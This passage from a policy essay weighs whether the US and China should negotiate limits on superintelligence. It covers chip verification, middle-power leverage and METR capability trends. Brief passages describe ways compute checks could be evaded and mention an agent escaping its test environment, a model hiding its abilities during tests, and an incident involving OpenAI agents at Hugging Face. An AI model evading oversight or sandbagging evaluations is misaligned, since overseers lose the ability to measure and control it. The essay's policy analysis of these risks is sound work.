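Inspectors who found the chips would also need to check how they were being used, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still letting finished models run. Inspectors could also measure power and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see if the results matched. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology it needs is one or two years away. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* still recommends that governments speed up the development of verification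 technology.

Devices built into chips could report the chips' location, limit how people use them or switch them off. Current chips have some of the necessary security features. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that devices able to resist a hostile government would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress by late 2025. Less secure versions could be ready in months. Owners could tamper with the chips or refuse to install the required software. Until such devices are reliable, inspectors would need to be at the site or make sure the chips stayed off.

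Spies and whistleblowers might find what the other methods miss. Building a secret data centre takes engineers, electricians and suppliers as well as researchers, and any of them might talk. MIRI's draft would ban retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel secrecy agreements that stopped them from reporting violations, and offer them and their families asylum. A government could still hire only people it trusted and tell each of them very little. These protections would probably work less well in China than in the United States.

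### What could defeat the checks

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train when the treaty began would take only 10^22 a little over four years later. Sixteen H100s could train it in about a week, without permission. Some advances come faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone accounted for roughly two years of progress.

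The research ban would have to slow this trend, or the limits would keep falling until they covered home computers. The ban is also the hardest part of the draft to verify. A completely new design might need very little compute from the start. A contributor to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thinks this is unlikely, because researchers have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. But people learn from far less data than AI does, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

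Distributed training could let many small sites do the work of one large site. For example, putting 16 H100s in each of 100 buildings would cost about $50 million in total. If the 1,600 chips could work together without losing speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The draft forbids this because it counts chips that work together as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to notice that the chips were connected. Slow links between the buildings would make training take longer, but developers have a commercial reason to solve that problem.

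Hidden sites matter even if they hold a small share of the world's chips. Plan A estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But that 1.5% is 15,000 H100-equivalents for every million in the world, enough to pass the limit in MIRI's draft in less than a day. Plan A and MIRI disagree about how much unmonitored computing is dangerous, which is harder to settle than the number of missing chips.

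The draft also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models could do little to advance research towards superintelligence. They warned that once AI could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to help build its successors. If so, a treaty signed now would need more intrusive checks than those in the 2025 draft. One such check would be finding out whether a data centre's AI agents were answering customers or designing a better model.

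### Could middle powers act without Washington and Beijing?

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition of less powerful countries that would act without waiting for the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition, and imports of AI services from them. These restrictions are meant to pressure the two superpowers into joining a verification system like the one in MIRI's draft.

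Some middle powers control important supplies. Taiwan has TSMC and the Netherlands has ASML. Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge. If these countries acted together, they could make it much harder for either superpower to expand its computing capacity.

But middle powers may not be free to use this influence. *Challenges to Chokepoints* points out that nobody has tested how much influence such supplies give a middle power over the leading ones, and examines the talks between the United States and the Netherlands from 2022 to 2024 on ASML's exports. During those talks, the Dutch government restricted sales to China, as Washington wanted. Fudan University reports that a committee of the US House of Representatives has since advanced a bill to align allies' controls on chip-making equipment with American ones.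 *Introducing Plan A* calls the places that design and make AI chips outside the two superpowers "client states kept on very short leashes".

Many of these countries also rely on the United States for their defence. Taiwan would take an enormous risk by cutting off the country it would most need in a war with China.

An embargo would also take time to work. The United States and China would keep the chips they already had, which last several years, and both have some chip factories of their own. The coalition could slow them sooner by withdrawing spare parts and maintenance for ASML's machines. That might delay the superpowers or persuade them to negotiate, but it probably wouldn't stop a project that was already close to superintelligence. Washington could also punish the coalition's members one at a time until it broke up.

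*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends nearly the opposite strategy. It argues that middle powers have leverage mainly because the United States needs them to beat China, so they should help the American side and secure a share of the benefits. In the version published by Forethought, they would supply chips in return for access to frontier AI, and might later demand switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promise. This could protect allies from being left behind, but it would also help the United States build superintelligence faster.

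Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a more modest proposal. It argues that middle powers can't match the two leaders in every part of AI and should build enough capacity and bargaining power to avoid subordination, and that industrial AI is their most realistic opening. That would give them more choice about whose AI to use, but it wouldn't enable them to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

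### Support from governments and legislators

There is no public record of any government or parliament endorsing the Statement on Superintelligence, the red lines call, MIRI's draft or Plan A. Former officials have signed the first two. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and former Irish president Mary Robinson among the first to sign the Statement on Superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress has a similar aim to that statement but is a separate text.

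The red lines call has the most support from serving politicians, who signed as individuals. They include Anna Ascani, a vice-president of Italy's Chamber of Deputies; Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky of the European Parliament; Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron of Britain's House of Lords; and the California state senator Scott Wiener.

Several Chinese organisations also signed the call, including the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. Z.ai evidently still plans to build a "fully self-training" model despite signing. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, signed too, but Tang's signature doesn't commit Taiwan to withholding chips.

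## Is it wise to leave superintelligence off the agenda for now?

Governments could keep discussing hackers, biological weapons and AI accidents while putting off negotiations over superintelligence. The United States and China are roughly doing this already, though neither has announced it as a policy. Some respectable arguments for waiting have nothing to do with elections or share prices, but the case against it doesn't require certainty that superintelligence is near.

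### A word too vague to regulate?

Diplomats can't easily limit something that nobody can define. The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and rejects the idea that AI is like a separate species. It also distinguishes what a system can do from the power it has over the world. It argues that people became powerful by using tools rather than through raw intelligence, and that AI is another tool. Developers could therefore control strong systems with fairly ordinary engineering, such as monitoring, circuit breakers, and giving each system only the access it needs.

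Narayanan and Kapoor warn that "drastic interventions" against superintelligence will make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For example, they say restricting AI to a few license holders would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient.

Other sceptics doubt the forecast itself. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the vocabulary of AI misdirects public concern and derails policy.

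But a treaty can limit the work that might lead to superintelligence without defining it. MIRI's draft, for example, caps the computation used in training, though because the concept is vague, people would still dispute where to set the cap. The pseudonymous essay *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) responds to the forecast more directly. For theahura, the question is whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything people can, and theahura has yet to hear a good reason why it wouldn't. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings.

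Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the "normal technology" framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs, and said people should take that possibility seriously.

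The condition matters for diplomacy because a government that waited for the discontinuity would begin negotiating only after it had started. The government could use the intervening years to build resilience, which would be useful whether or not the discontinuity came, but resilience would protect much less against a system that nobody could control.

### Small agreements first

Six days before the Washington summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down but they still have plenty to talk about". Xiao had suggested an agenda earlier that month. Its most promising topic was misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, whom both governments fear. The two governments could identify critical infrastructure that needs special protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable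 AI-enabled cyber operations. Officials could also compare ways of testing models and reporting malfunctions. Xiao thought protecting children and helping workers adapt might be the least sensitive topics.

Sun (2026), Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, gives the reason for this order in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. The two countries lack trust and arms control is hard to verify, so Sun recommends starting in less sensitive areas. Over time, they might come to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. The break-in at Hugging Face is a small example of shared interests because, as Xiao notes, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agents.

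MacCarthy and Schonander favour what Sheehan calls "parallel" action, in which each government shares its methods and adopts whatever it finds useful, whether or not the other does the same. They see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example. Biden and Xi both already wanted humans to control the decision to use these weapons, so the two sides had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement.

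But parallel action can achieve only what each country would do anyway. Years of comparing test methods would give officials little practice in negotiating and checking a limit that each country would accept only if the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander don't claim otherwise. They would postpone red lines until the two sides had rebuilt some trust, and don't think the talks should aim even for shared norms.

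Past cases don't show clearly whether small steps lead to larger ones. After the 2024 nuclear statement, 18 months passed without AI talks. In 1963, the hotline agreement came less than seven weeks before the test ban, but the Cuban crisis probably explains both. Supporters of the narrow approach can reply that the obstacle is political. Xiao advises both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If such a move can stop modest talks, it could probably stop a grand bargain too.

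### The cost of failing in public

If Trump and Xi announced negotiations on superintelligence and the talks collapsed, opponents in both countries would say AI diplomacy was hopeless, and the incident channel might collapse too. The failure of the biological weapons protocol in 2001, for example, kept verification off the agenda for years.

The two sides' opening positions suggest that failure is a real possibility. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants safety agreements that place "some constraints" on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University rejects "being folded passively" into rules that the United States alone has defined, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

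An ambitious negotiation can also produce something useful even if it fails. Governments failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests but still reached a partial one, while the negotiators of 2001 had no smaller agreement to fall back on. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that governments could lower the risk by preparing a smaller agreement in advance and keeping the incident channel separate. Governments could also explore the subject before any leader's reputation depended on it. Sun recommends unofficial talks among scholars and retired officers, though mainly for military AI.

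### Keeping options open

In 2026, the research organisation RAND published a strategy for how the United States could approach superintelligence, summarised by Clark in *Import AI 473*. RAND describes seven possible strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a verified global moratorium and, if everything else fails, hardened settlements where some people might survive. The best choice depends on facts that nobody knows, so RAND recommends "Freedom of Action", which means building the ability to choose later.

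RAND would postpone the choice, but its approach requires a lot of work now. The United States would invest in AI safety and develop tools to monitor frontier AI at home and abroad. It would also build technology to verify possible agreements, modernise its security agencies and write plans for emergencies. The "Rideout" strategy of Frelinger and Mueller, also published by RAND, shares the aim of preserving long-term options.

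Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration, another of RAND's seven options. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts, headlights or brakes. If he is right, the US government is postponing a decision without doing what RAND thinks would make waiting sensible.

A government that waits might lose some options even if it prepares well. If better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for training, a moratorium that is feasible now may not be in five years. China might also distrust the preparations, because monitoring foreign computing and modernising the armed forces look much the same whether a country is keeping its options open or has already decided to seek dominance.

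Acting too early could close options too. Clark also summarises a research agenda on pacing AI, which lists several dangers:

- Limits are hard to undo if governments get them wrong, as the history of nuclear power suggests.
- A pause could create a false sense of security and, like Plan A, leave more computing power ready for a later race.
- Later limits might be more precise, because better AI could help design and enforce them.

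The same agenda includes the questions of who should decide when a danger has reached the point where limits apply, and how those limits should end. Governments could try to agree on the answers now and impose no limits until the danger appeared. This would preserve more freedom than an immediate ban, but they would have to put superintelligence on the diplomatic agenda.

### Can negotiators keep up?

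METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

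At that rate, horizons double every 3.6 months. They would grow about sevenfold in ten months, roughly the time between the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban, and about a hundredfold in the two years that experts have to draft rules on autonomous weapons. A hundred times 27 hours is 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The trend may not last, and a model with that horizon would not necessarily be superintelligent. But if the trend did hold, the technology would change greatly while diplomats were writing rules for it.

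AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

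Progress on software tasks with checkable answers may be a misleading guide to progress elsewhere. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically during training.

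In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. A projection based on METR's measure gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts those estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The tasks differed, some may have been impossible, and Anthropic may be further ahead.

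Statisticians have also examined the measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that it is much easier for AI to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

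An error in the length of AI's horizons matters less than an error in how fast they grow. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an overestimate by a factor of 2.3 would put the forecast off by only about four months. Even Naam's factor of 133 would mean a delay of about two years, if AI were improving equally fast at real work. Naam thinks it isn't, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If Naam is right, negotiators have considerably more time.

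Rapid progress can also be a reason not to write a detailed treaty, since its technical limits might be out of date before anyone ratified it. Leaders could make a short political commitment faster and let experts revise the details, but they would still have to discuss superintelligence.

### Definitions before an emergency

The US–China incident channel has no published definition of an incident yet. An official who received a warning about "loss of control" might not know whether an agent had left its test environment or whether nobody could shut it down. Communication is harder still because the people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, while governments make the decisions. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and has proposed talks on terminology and joint or parallel exercises, which could expose misunderstandings before an emergency.

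None of this strictly requires governments to discuss superintelligence. They could define an incident by what a system did, such as entering a computer network without permission, not by how intelligent it was. Supporters of narrow talks generally want such definitions. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in each government.

It is harder to classify discoveries made inside a laboratory, such as finding that a model was hiding its abilities during tests or that AI had taken over most of the research. Whether these count as incidents depends on what governments think they could lead to. If governments never discuss that, the first warning may come only after a system has escaped. But insisting on reports of such discoveries could delay agreement on simpler cases.

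### What rivals infer from silence

Cai describes a paradox in which each country seeks safety through a technological lead and both may end up less secure. Poor information deepens the problem because it gives both sides reason to prepare for the worst. An official in Beijing has to judge American plans from chip orders, company essays and Trump's slogans, while an American official has to guess what Z.ai means when it says it wants a "fully self-training" model. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that either country's intelligence on the other's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify a war, and sees no obvious threshold for an attack.

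Talks might not improve their guesses much, because governments can lie. In 1946, Gromyko proposed a ban on atomic weapons while Stalin was building a bomb. A reassuring conversation about superintelligence could make a government less watchful than it should be.

Facts that outsiders can check are harder to fake than promises. According to Naam, OpenAI now publishes detailed data on how well AI performs in its own research, and Google is starting to do the same. Even without a treaty, such data could show a foreign government whether self-improvement was close. It could also help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions.

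### Will the leader still want to bargain?

A country may see less reason to accept limits as its lead grows. The gap between American and Chinese models looked fairly small in 2026. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley when Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came close to matching the best American models. If AI accelerates research most at the leading company, the gap could widen quickly, and China would have less to offer in exchange for American restraint. The United States could also wait too long and lose its lead, as it did with the atomic bomb.

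In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a comfortable lead makes it easier to pause. The two arguments make different assumptions about what a leader wants. A leader who mainly fears an accident can use a lead to gain time, but one who believes that "whoever wins AI, wins" will want to finish.

A large lead might not last, either. Clark summarises a paper by the researcher Toby Ord, who argues that self-improvement will eventually run into limits such as the time needed to train each new model. Rivals could then catch up, and the two sides might find it easier to bargain as equals. But Ord doesn't think this makes the process safe. If AI sped up research tenfold before hitting those limits, each year would bring ten years of progress at the old rate.

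### The facts in dispute

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: AI will soon automate its own development, the resulting systems will far outperform people at virtually every cognitive task, and the world will change radically soon afterwards. The case for negotiating now depends mostly on the first two, because a system inside a laboratory could be dangerous before most businesses had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that a system has little power until people give it access to the world.

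Experts disagree about the first two claims as well. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if present trends hold, but that it "is not a given". Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate its own research sooner because of METR's findings on Anthropic, but still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" because a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress later.

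The table combines these questions with three of the uncertainties RAND identified: how close the danger is, whether states can restrain AI, and whether one state could gain a decisive advantage.

| Question | Answer that favours waiting | Answer that favours negotiating now | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close is dangerous AI? | Decades away, or impossible | A few years away | Fast progress on checkable tasks; weaker results on judgment and in company use |
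| Will AI research keep speeding itself up? | Compute or training time will limit it | Each improvement will make the next one easier | About a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with most of the key evidence unpublished |
| Can states restrain each other? | Not yet, but better verification will come | Yes, while training still needs many chips | Large clusters are detectable; better algorithms reduce the need for them |
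| Would the first to build it gain a lasting advantage? | No, rivals would soon catch up | Yes, so the winner would have no reason to bargain | None that is direct |
| Do small agreements lead to larger ones? | Yes, by building trust | No, they take the place of larger ones | Mixed, from a few nuclear and AI cases |

Some answers can support either side. For example, if restraint were never possible, negotiating now would waste effort, but waiting for a better moment wouldn't help either. People who agree on every row could also disagree about whether it would be worse to limit a useful technology unnecessarily or to miss a chance to prevent a disaster.

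Further measurements of AI could help answer the first two questions. Whether states can restrain each other is harder to find out without negotiating, and a failed negotiation could make the next one more difficult.
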